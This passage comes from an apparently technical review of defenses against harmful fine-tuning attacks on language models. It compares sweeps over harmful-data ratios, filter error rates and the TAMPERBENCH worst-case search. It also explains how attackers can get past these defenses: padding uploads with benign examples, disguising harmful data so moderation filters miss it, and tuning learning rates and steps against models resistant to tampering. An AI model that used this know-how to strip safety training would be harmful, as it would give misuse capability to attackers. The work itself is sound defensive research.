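where the refusal is a generic sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". It then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to one:

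weight of example i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(scoreⱼ) over the batch

A safe model assigns a high probability to a refusal after a harmful question, so the harmful example gets a low score. In a batch with 12 benign examples and four harmful ones, the harmful examples receive about 0.2% of the total weight if their scores are 5 lower than the benign scores, compared with 25% in ordinary training. If the gap shrinks to 1, they receive about 11%.

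The gap can shrink because the model that assigns the weights is also being trained. If it learns some harmful behavior, it becomes less likely to refuse, so harmful examples gain weight and it learns more harmful behavior. This feedback would produce a curve that stays flat and then rises abruptly. Antibody's safety training tries to prevent the feedback by extending Booster's approach to make harmful examples produce small gradients, and by training the model to keep refusing even after a simulated harmful step.

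At 20% harmful data on GSM8K, the undefended model scored 23.9. The changes that extend Booster lowered the score to 13.0, the weighting lowered it to 4.4, and the extra refusal training lowered it to 1.2. As the harmful share rose from 0% to 25%, the score rose from 1.0 to 1.3 with the defense and from 2.1 to 27.9 without it. Accuracy at 25% was 14.4% with the defense and 10.5% without it.

The sweep stops at 250 harmful examples, so it doesn't reach the point where the feedback might start. Other experiments in the paper give some idea of where that could happen:

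- Antibody's harmful score began to rise significantly when the learning rate reached 0.0001, the rate used in the Antidote sweep.
- On AlpacaEval at 20% harmful data, Antibody scored 24.2, better than the undefended model's 39.5 but worse than Lisa's 11.4. Training lasted 100 epochs, but long training can't be the whole explanation, because Antibody stayed below 10 after 100 epochs on GSM8K. The open-ended benign questions may be harder to tell from harmful ones than math problems are.
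- On SST2 with the larger Gemma-2-9B model, Antibody scored 11.3. Booster followed by Lisa scored 4.1.

The paper also varies the file size while keeping harmful data at 20%. Larger files generally made models both more accurate and more harmful, but the paper shows this comparison only in a chart. It gives exact scores by file size for Booster, with and without Antibody's refusal training. The refusal training lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 200 harmful examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 500. Without the weighting during fine-tuning, the refusal training only delays the damage, as the alignment-stage defenses do.

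Very high harmful-data ratios could also weaken Antibody, because its weighting can't reduce the influence of a batch that contains only harmful examples. At 90% harmful data, about 19% of 16-example batches would be entirely harmful (0.9¹⁶), so extending the sweep to that ratio would test this directly.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu and colleagues designed, assigns weights across the whole file and learns them during training. The method treats the model and the example weights as unknown quantities to infer from the customer's file and a set of safety examples. In practice, each round updates the model on the safety data and the weighted file together, then updates the weights of the examples. Leaving out the noise and constants, the weight update is

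change in wᵢ = −sᵢ × (lossᵢ − average loss)

where sᵢ is the example's current share of the total weight, and the average loss uses the same shares. An example that fits the model worse than average loses weight, and one that fits better gains it. Because the model is also learning from safety data, harmful answers tend to fit badly. The comparison with the average matters. When Hu and colleagues let each weight change independently, all the weights fell, including those of the benign examples, and the model learned the task poorly.

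The provider doesn't need to know the harmful ratio, so the predicted curve is flat. The measured curve is flat as well.

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Harmful score, Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy, Bayesian Data Scheduler | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | — |

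The score also stays between 0.9 and 1.2 as the file grows from 500 to 2,000 examples, with 10% of them harmful, and it stays below 2 with only 100 safety examples. Hu and colleagues report scores of around 1 for harmful data from a different source and for identity-shift examples.

The shares always add up to one, so in an all-harmful file the scheduler can only move weight from one harmful example to another. The score of 1.8 in that run therefore suggests that the protection came mostly from the safety data, which enter every model update. The published update rule supports this explanation. It counts each of the 1,000 safety examples once, while the shares of the whole customer file add up to one, so the safety data would dominate unless the code rescales the shares. Training with the same safety data and equal weights for all the customer's examples would show how much the scheduling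 adds.

Overlapping data could also make the results look better, since Hu and colleagues mostly followed the Booster setup, which had the overlap problem described earlier.

### Removing harmful examples

A filter should have the same effect as reducing the number of harmful examples in an undefended run. If it catches 90% of them, a file with 500 harmful examples should do about as much damage as an unfiltered file with 50. How well the filter works depends on how little its scores for harmful examples overlap with its scores for benign ones.

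Suppose the filter's scores for benign and harmful examples follow two bell curves of the same width, and the filter removes everything more than two standard deviations above the benign average. It then removes 2.3% of the benign data whatever the harmful ratio. The number of harmful examples left depends on the distance between the two averages.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Harmful examples caught | Left from 100 | Left from 500 | Left from 900 |
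|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| 3 | 84% | 16 | 79 | 143 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 11 | 20 |

As few as ten harmful examples can do serious damage, so even the best filter in this table might fail against 500.

*GradShield*, published in May 2026, tries to make harmful examples more separable by scoring their effect on training instead of their content. Its definition of an example's harmfulness is how much safer the final model would be if training had skipped that example. Measuring this exactly would take a separate fine-tuning run for every example, so the researchers approximate it:

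harmfulness score = (update direction for the example) · (gradient of a safety measure)

The safety measure is the model's preference for "I" over "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful question, since refusals usually begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". A training step moves the weights against the update direction, so a positive product means that learning from the example would make the model less safe. The score needs only one harmful test question, because scores from a single question correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

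This score separated all three kinds of harmful data in the experiments from benign dialogue summaries and Alpaca instructions. OpenAI's moderation score didn't separate identity-shift examples from benign data at all. The researchers also tried to evade their own filter by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". The attack success rate was 7% with the filter and 100% without it.

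GradShield still has to choose a cutoff without knowing how many harmful examples the file contains. A simple rule sets the cutoff two standard deviations above the average score of the whole file, but it catches a smaller share of the harmful examples as the ratio grows, because they raise the average and widen the spread. With the average harmful and harmless scores four standard deviations apart, as in the last row of the table, that rule would catch about 68% of the harmful examples at p = 0.1 but less than 1% at p = 0.5. GradShield therefore also fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. If two curves fit much better than one, it sorts the examples into two groups and sets the cutoff at the highest score in the lower group.

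The provider then fine-tunes on the remaining data and tests the model. If the model fails the safety test, GradShield lowers the cutoff and tries again. If the model performs too poorly on the customer's task, GradShield raises the cutoff. These are the attack success rates in the sweep, in percent, with n = 1,000.

| Harmful ratio | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
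| GradShield, one search | 1 | 2 | 26 | 45 | 95 |
| GradShield, two searches | — | — | 1 | 0 | 25 |

One search works up to 300 harmful examples, lets more and more of them through at 500 and 700, and has almost no effect at 900. Adding a second search makes the filter work up to 70% harmful data. The paper doesn't explain why the first search fails, but when nearly all the data are harmful, the two bell curves may split the harmful examples into two groups instead of separating them from the benign ones. After two searches, the summaries' overlap with the reference summaries stays at or above 0.51, the score with no defense at 90% harmful data, so the filter doesn't seem to remove much useful data.

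In practice, the model behind the 25% at the right of the table would probably not reach a customer, because GradShield rejects the job if no cutoff gives a model that passes both tests. For a filter with a final safety test, high ratios mean extra computing time and more rejected jobs. A clean file takes almost no extra computing time, since the provider first fine-tunes on the whole file and stops there if the model passes. For a contaminated four-epoch job, that first run takes four epochs, the scoring takes about one, and each search takes up to four more, so the total is up to about nine epochs with one search and 13 with two.

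GradShield depends on an accurate safety test. The researchers assume they have one, and they exclude backdoors and attacks hidden in ciphers, which a standard safety test would miss. The filter also needs a safe starting model. When they computed the scores with models already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated benign from harmful examples, and models trained on the filtered files became highly harmful. GradShield avoids this by scoring the whole file once, before training. Antibody recomputes its weights as the model changes, so they could stop separating benign from harmful examples partway through a job.

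### Protecting or repairing the weights

Parameter-protecting defenses are based on the assumption that a limited part of the network carries safety behavior. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing the layers that matter most for safety, so that training on the customer's data can't change them. Safe LoRA projects the adapter's weights into a subspace meant to preserve safety. *Surgery* (2026) constrains the model's attention during fine-tuning. Antidote removes harmful weights after fine-tuning, and Panacea adds a corrective perturbation.

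Antidote's repair is a form of pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. Huang and colleagues run 2,000 harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and give each weight j an importance score:

importance of weight j = |wⱼ| × average size of the input that wⱼ multiplies

Antidote sets to zero the 20% of weights (5% for GSM8K) it ranks as most responsible for harmful answers. The reasoning is that these are the large weights that receive strong inputs while the model processes harmful text, and that it shouldn't matter how training produced them. Harmfulness should therefore stay low at any harmful-data ratio or learning rate. The Antidote sweep uses 5,000 SST2 examples.

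| | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, undefended | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Harmful score, Antidote | 52.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy, undefended | 95.9 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Accuracy, Antidote | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 91.7 |

Antidote lowers the plateau by about 15 points and lowers accuracy by about two points. It removes between 57% and 69% of the damage that the harmful examples cause, measured from each model's harmful score at p = 0. It removes none of the damage at p = 0 itself, where more than half of the answers are harmful with or without it. If the pruned weights held the model's harmful behavior, that score should have fallen too. A customer who fine-tunes on clean data would therefore lose about two points of accuracy with no gain in safety.

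Panacea's published sweep, from 0 to 20% harmful data, is too narrow to show whether its curve levels off.

The evidence on Safe LoRA conflicts. *GradShield* tested it on a fixed mixture of 1,000 benign and 100 harmful examples. When the benign examples were dialogue summaries and the harmful ones were questions and answers, the attack success rate was 99% with Safe LoRA and 98% with no defense. When four other benign tasks replaced the summaries, the rates were 94% to 99% with Safe LoRA and 96% to 99% without it. With identity-shift data, the rate was 62% with Safe LoRA and 75% without it, but Safe LoRA's rate varied by 29 points between seeds, so the difference may be noise. In the sweep in *Beyond Average Safety*, Safe LoRA lowered the harmful score on SST2 from 54.6 to 36.3 at 50% harmful data.

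The two papers use different models, harmful data and judges, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The single mixture in *GradShield* also couldn't have shown a delay, because the undefended model is already on the plateau at 100 harmful examples. A defense that raised the half-rise dose from five examples to 20 would look useless there. Safe LoRA needs testing at lower doses with the same model and data.

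### Can harmful data get around the protected weights?

When part of a network is frozen, fine-tuning on harmful examples searches for values of the remaining weights that make the harmful answers likely. If no such values exist, the plateau will be lower. If they do exist, enough harmful data and enough steps will probably find them, and freezing will only delay the damage.

Freezing some of a model's layers may not stop the attack. The adaptors that broke the undefended models in the Lisa and GradShield experiments had rank 8, so they were tiny compared with the models. An attack that needs so few trainable weights can easily fit in the layers that a provider leaves unfrozen. The Lisa paper also cites a 2024 result by Wei and colleagues that freezing safety-critical weights doesn't effectively stop the attack. But a failure in one setup doesn't show that every choice of frozen weights must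 fail.

A sweep could settle the question for a given defense. It should run from a clean file to an all-harmful one, with at least one learning rate well above the default, and include these three models:

- the undefended model
- the model with its safety weights frozen or constrained
- a model with the same number of randomly chosen weights frozen

The random control is needed because freezing any large part of a network may slow all learning, including harmful learning. If the protected curve stays below the other two up to the all-harmful run, freezing the safety weights does limit the damage. If it meets them at a high harmful-data ratio, the defense only raises the ratio needed to do the same damage. It would also be useful if the protected curve were far below the others at zero harmful data, since most customers fine-tune on benign data.

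Fine-tuning can't adapt to a repair mask that the provider computes afterward, but the harmful examples may change more weights than the mask covers. Antidote's sweep shows little sign of this, since its score rises by 3.3 points between 250 and 2,500 harmful examples, about the same as the undefended model's 3.5. A customer who expected the repair could train for more epochs or at a higher learning rate, or use harmful data unlike the 2,000 examples that define the mask.

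### The curves side by side

The table gives each defense's result at the highest ratio that still included task data, with the undefended model's result in parentheses. The GradShield and Safe LoRA rows aren't directly comparable with the others because their attack success rates are based on refusal phrases, and they have a summary-overlap score instead of accuracy.

| Defense | Ratios tested | Harmful score at the highest ratio | Task accuracy there | Curve compared with the undefended model's |
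|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa, own paper | 0–100% | 45.3 at 90% (53.2) | 88.1 (89.7) | Same clean point, later rise, plateau about 8 points lower |
| Lisa, Antidote paper | 0–50% | 72.1 at 50% (80.2) | 91.2 (93.7) | Same clean point, still rising at 50% |
| Antibody | 0–25% | 1.3 at 25% (27.9) | 14.4 (10.5) | Flat throughout a narrow range |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 0–100% | 1.5 at 90% (61.7 at 20%, the last undefended run) | 92.9 (92.9 at 20%) | Flat throughout |
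| GradShield, up to two searches | 10–90% | 25 at 90% (97) | 0.51 (0.51) | Near zero up to 70%, then rising |
| Antidote | 0–50% | 64.5 at 50% (80.2) | 91.7 (93.7) | Same clean point, plateau about 15 points lower |
| Safe LoRA, *GradShield* test | 9% only | 99 (98) | 0.52 (0.53) | No curve, and no benefit at the one ratio tested |

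## Judging whether a low ratio resembles a real attacker

Many of the sweeps in the last two sections stop at 50% harmful data or below. Their results are useful to a provider only if the files it receives fall in the same range, which depends on who uploads them.

### Three people and the ratios they imply

In the accidental case described in the survey by Huang and colleagues, a careless customer has a real task and a file that happens to contain some harmful material. Nobody chose the harmful share, so it is probably small. The content is probably milder than in a sweep, too. For example, a support log in which staff politely turn away abusive messages teaches a model something close to refusal. The BeaverTails pairs used in most sweeps are therefore harsher than what an accident would probably include. The red-teaming examples that raised GradShield's undefended model to only 16% may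 be a closer match.

Several published sweeps start at 5% harmful data, which may already be too high to represent a customer who includes it by accident. In a file of 5,000 examples, that customer would have to overlook 250 dangerous answers.

A deliberate customer knows what is in the file. The survey describes a legal motive, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a simpler one, using the model for harmful or illegal purposes such as phishing. In both cases, the benign examples are there only to hide the harmful ones.

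An attacker who has the model's weights, usually because the developer published them, doesn't need to hide harmful examples among benign ones. No provider screens the file or chooses the training settings, so the natural ratio is 100% harmful data, which Rosati and colleagues used to attack RepNoise.

| | Careless customer | Deliberate customer | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
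| Chooses the harmful share | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses the training settings | Few or none | Few or none | All |
| Faces a provider's screening | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs the benign task to work | Yes | Only as cover | No |
| Likely harmful share | A few percent or less | Whatever gets through | 100% |

The last row is a judgment from each person's situation, and no measurement of real files stands behind it.

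### The case for low ratios

The argument in the Vaccine paper that ordinary screening would catch higher ratios has some arithmetic behind it. In the survey, Huang and colleagues tested the BeaverTails moderation model as a filter for training data. It missed 7.71% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones. If m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

flagged share of the file = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

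The filter flags 3.6% of a clean file and 48% of a file that is half harmful, which is easy to notice. When 1% of the file is harmful (p = 0.01), it flags 4.5%. In a file of 1,000 examples, that is about 45 flagged examples instead of 36, and chance alone moves the number by about six in either direction, so the contaminated file looks normal. A provider that screens whole files therefore pushes customers who deliberately include harmful data toward low ratios.

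The survey's claim that accidental contamination is more common also favors low ratios. If a provider has a thousand careless customers for every malicious one, protection at 1% harmful data improves far more models than protection at 50%. But harm doesn't depend only on the number of damaged models. A careless customer's users may never send a harmful request that the damaged model would answer, whereas a malicious customer will send one immediately. The survey similarly treats deliberate attacks as the rarer case but the one that could permanently shut down a fine-tuning service.

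Low ratios are also hard for the customer to notice. In the Vaccine sweep, the undefended model's accuracy on film reviews barely changed with the ratio, and Huang and colleagues point out that nobody could detect the attack from task performance alone. That is a good reason to test low ratios, but high ratios can also escape an accuracy check when the task is easy. In one experiment in the Lisa paper, the undefended model still labelled 93.8% of the reviews correctly when 80% of its 5,000 training examples were harmful.

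### The case against low ratios

A deliberate customer sets both p and n, and can always lower the ratio by padding the file with benign examples.

Padding harmful data with benign examples costs an attacker money, but not much. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes attackers by their training budget, and a hosted service that bills by the token charges for benign examples as well as harmful ones. In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five passes, or less than 0.4 cents per example per pass. At that price, one pass through 5,000 examples of similar length would cost less than $20.

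A customer who wants dangerous instructions also has little reason to care whether the model labels film reviews correctly. The collapse in fine-tune accuracy at very high harmful-data ratios is therefore no reason to leave those ratios out of a sweep.

A customer who attacks deliberately is therefore limited mainly by how many harmful examples get past the provider. Most of the earlier evidence suggests that this number matters more than the harmful share of the data.

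### The effective ratio after screening

The same two error rates show what reaches the training run if the provider deletes every flagged example and trains on the rest. Of the harmful examples, a share m survives. Of the harmless ones, a share 1 − f survives. The effective ratio is

p_eff = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The table applies this to a file of 5,000 examples, with m = 7.71% and f = 3.64%.

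| Uploaded ratio | Harmful examples uploaded | Share of file flagged | Harmful examples left | Benign examples left | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 4.5% | 4 | 4,770 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 500 | 12.5% | 39 | 4,336 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 48.0% | 193 | 2,409 | 7% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 83.4% | 347 | 482 | 42% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 92.3% | 386 | 0 | 100% |

The filter nearly solves the problem for the careless customer whose data is 1% harmful. It deletes 46 of the 50 harmful examples, but also 180 harmless ones. An honest customer that works on topics close to sensitive subjects, such as a clinic or a security company, would presumably lose more harmless examples.

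The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of harmful to harmless examples. The filter multiplies the odds by m / (1 − f), or 0.08. An effective ratio of 5% therefore corresponds to an upload that is 40% harmful before filtering, 10% to one that is 58% harmful, and 20% to one that is 76% harmful. Since nearly all published sweeps train on the mixture without filtering it, a provider with such a filter should compare its filtered files with those mixtures. For that provider, the Vaccine sweep's range of 0 to 20% covers uploads that are up to 76% harmful.

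The number of harmful examples left after filtering is less reassuring. A file of 5,000 examples, half of them harmful, still contains 193 harmful ones after filtering. An undefended model can lose many of its refusals after ten, and in the Lisa experiments the harmful score was halfway to its plateau at roughly 90. The filter multiplies the number of harmful examples an attacker has to upload by 1/m, or about 13, which delays the rise in the dose-response curve but doesn't lower its plateau.

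A provider can also reject any file whose flagged share is too high. If the limit is 10%, the formula for the flagged share implies that files with up to about 7.2% harmful data will pass, and the number of harmful examples left after deletion depends on the length of the file.

| File size | Harmful examples uploaded at the limit | Harmful examples left after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 | 6 |
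| 5,000 | 359 | 28 |
| 50,000 | 3,587 | 277 |

All three files have the same uploaded ratio and the same effective ratio of 0.6%. A provider that wants to limit the dose has to cap the number of flagged examples or the file size, or allow a lower percentage in longer files.

All of these figures depend on the filter missing the same share of harmful data whatever the data look like. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that guard models flag disguised harmful data much less often, so a customer who intends to attack can change the miss rate as well as p and n. If the filter missed half of the harmful examples instead of 7.71%, a 5,000-example upload that was 10% harmful would still contain 250 of them instead of 39. The 7.71% comes from a single moderation model, and GradShield's results with Llama Guard showed that a filter's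 protection can vary widely between kinds of harmful data, even undisguised ones.

### Lisa behind a filter

In the Lisa paper, Huang and colleagues tested filtering the file as well as defending the training run. They screened files of 5,000 SST2 and harmful examples with the BeaverTails moderation model, deleted what it flagged, and fine-tuned on the rest with and without Lisa. The counts in the top row come from the 7.71% miss rate, and the other rows are percentages from the paper. The unfiltered scores differ from those in the paper's main sweep, so they are comparable only with each other.

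| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples expected past the filter | 39 | 77 | 193 | 308 | 386 |
| Harmful score, undefended | 46.2 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| Harmful score, filter only | 35.0 | 38.8 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 37.2 |
| Harmful score, Lisa only | 37.3 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Harmful score, filter and Lisa | 34.2 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
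| Accuracy, filter and Lisa | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 30.3 |

With the filter, the undefended model's score rises from 35.0 at p = 0.1 to 43.2 at p = 0.8, along with the number of harmful examples that pass through it. At p = 0.8 the filter's benefit falls to 2.2 points, which sampling error could explain. A provider that relied on this filter alone would therefore get good protection at 10% harmful data and almost none at 80%.

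The apparent exception, a drop to 37.2 at p = 1, may come from a shorter training run, since filtering left only about 386 examples. If the run still lasted 20 epochs in batches of five, it took only about 1,500 updates, compared with 20,000 for an unfiltered file. In the Vaccine paper's run, the undefended model had barely begun to lose its safety training after that many updates.

Filtering and Lisa together keep the score between 33.7 and 35.5 at every ratio, and they reduce accuracy very little as long as the file contains some film reviews. This is probably because each defense works in the range where the other is weak. In the main sweep, Lisa's score rose halfway to its plateau at about 470 harmful examples, and the filter never lets through more than about 386. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on the file size. With a file of 50,000 examples at p = 0.5, more than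 1,900 harmful examples would remain after filtering, well past Lisa's halfway point, and the combination should do worse. Results with n fixed at 5,000 can't show this, but one more run would test it.

The experiment also uses the same moderation model to filter the training data and to judge the fine-tuned model's answers. The harmful examples that survive the filter are the ones the moderation model classified as harmless, so a model fine-tuned on them might give harmful answers that the moderation model also misses. The filtered scores may therefore be too low, and a second judge from a different source would show by how much. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails as well, which probably makes the filter look better than it would on an attacker's own data.

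### What providers screen and what customers send

According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google began filtering uploaded datasets after the first papers on harmful fine-tuning, which limited the attack in its original form. They give Llama Guard and an IBM guard model as examples of these filters. They don't report the error rates of the companies' filters or the share of flagged examples at which either company rejects a file.

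Anyone who wants to place a particular service on the horizontal axis of a sweep needs current answers from that provider to a few questions:

- Does the service delete flagged examples and train on the rest, or reject the file?
- Does the limit apply to the share of flagged examples or to their number?
- How long can a file be, and how many epochs can a customer choose?
- How often does the filter miss harmful data unlike the data its developers trained it on?

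A provider could supply the missing figures on accidental contamination from its own screening records. Rearranging the formula for the flagged share gives an estimate of the true harmful share:

estimated p = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

If the filter flags 4.5% of all customer data, the estimated harmful share is about 1%. An estimate this low is fragile. The 3.64% false-alarm rate comes from one test set, and if the rate on real customer data were 4.5%, the filter would flag the same share with no harmful uploads. Even if the published rates hold, only about one in five flagged examples is harmful when the harmful share is 1%. To determine the actual share, the provider would have to read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged data.

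This measurement would help decide which ratios a sweep should include for careless customers. It would be less informative about deliberate attackers, because their past uploads reflect the screening rules at the time, and they would upload different data if the rules changed.

### When the attacker holds the weights

In their survey, Huang and colleagues give two reasons for leaving this attacker out of their threat model. First, a person who breaks their own copy of a model has no obvious motive, and the developer isn't clearly responsible for the result. Second, defense looks nearly impossible, since the attacker controls every setting and could even present some other broken model as a fine-tuned version of the developer's.

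Both points concern blame, and they matter much less if the attacker only wants to use the model. A stronger version of the objection about swapping models is that defending one model gains little if an equally capable model without the defense is available to download. But that depends on what other developers release, and it doesn't show whether a developer's own defense works.

For this attacker, it is more useful to plot harmfulness against the amount of training than against the harmful ratio. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines two standards based on the number of training steps. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness stays below a chosen threshold however many steps the attacker takes. It has weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes at least a certain number of steps, ideally more than the attacker can run. On the plot, strong resistance appears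 as a low plateau and weak resistance as a delayed rise. The paper recommends testing with as many examples or epochs as possible, and with learning rates that range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. It also recommends that researchers design attacks against their own defense, as an attacker who knew the method would.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed mixture with a search over attack settings and reports the worst case. It covers nine ways of tampering and 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, including one in French and three that combine the data with jailbreak phrasing. Two fine-tune it on benign text, and the last disturbs its internal representations without changing its weights.

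Search software ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model and a fine-tuning attack. It varied the learning rate across a thousandfold range, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA attacks, the adaptor size. An automated judge scored each resulting model from 0 to 1 on whether it answered harmful questions and how specific and convincing its answers were. The researchers kept the most harmful trial in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10%.

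That last condition serves the same purpose as fine-tune accuracy in a ratio sweep, but it suits this attacker better, because someone who holds the weights wants a competent model and doesn't care about its accuracy on film reviews. Without the condition, the search can select a model that has lost much of its general ability. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in the full fine-tuning run that maximized its harm score.

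All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks and published. The best of these lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. It was trained with TAR, a method that simulates attacks during safety training. But it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven alignment-stage defenses to three models, using the settings from the original papers. On the two chat-tuned models, Booster changed the average score under the harmful attacks by no more than 0.04.

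The most useful experiment for readers of ratio sweeps compares a weak attack with a strong one. The weak attack used 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps, which is only about 20 harmful exposures with the benchmark's batches of 16, against 2,000 in the Vaccine paper's default run. The researchers tuned Booster's settings against the weak attack, then searched for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned model. Under the weak attack, tuning cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Under the strong LoRA attack, every version of every defended model scored at least 0.82.

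A ratio sweep that kept its training settings fixed and stopped at a few percent would have produced the 0.07, and the defense would have looked successful. That conclusion would hold for a careless customer but not for an attacker with the weights, who would first change the settings that the sweep holds constant. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same gap across the field. Papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands of adversarial steps or more, but the best defenses have withstood only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

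The search also shows that a well-tuned attack needs little harmful data. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best score rose only from about 0.63 to 0.7 when the number of harmful examples increased from 64 to 3,000. In a preliminary test with a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 64 examples were enough for a score of 0.93.

A ratio sweep can provide information that TAMPERBENCH doesn't. TAMPERBENCH doesn't search over the harmful share, and its weak and strong LoRA attacks differ in both the share (2% and 100%) and the number of steps (up to 64 and up to 1,024), so its results don't show where between them a defense fails. Choosing the highest of 40 noisy scores pushes the reported worst case upward for every model. The limit on lost ability is also noisy because it relies on 560 questions. For a model that answers 45% correctly, a 10% drop is 4.5 points, only about twice the standard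 error of the score. However, 40 trials may miss the strongest attack, so a low worst-case score wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

Its results also overstate the danger from customers of a hosted service, who can't choose a learning rate if the provider sets it. A provider can use the same method but search only the settings its customers control. If they can set only the number of epochs, testing five values at each of the eight doses suggested earlier takes 40 runs per defense, compared with 24 for a sweep with three seeds and fixed epochs. The runs should use files that have passed through the provider's filter, and the table should report the worst result at each dose.
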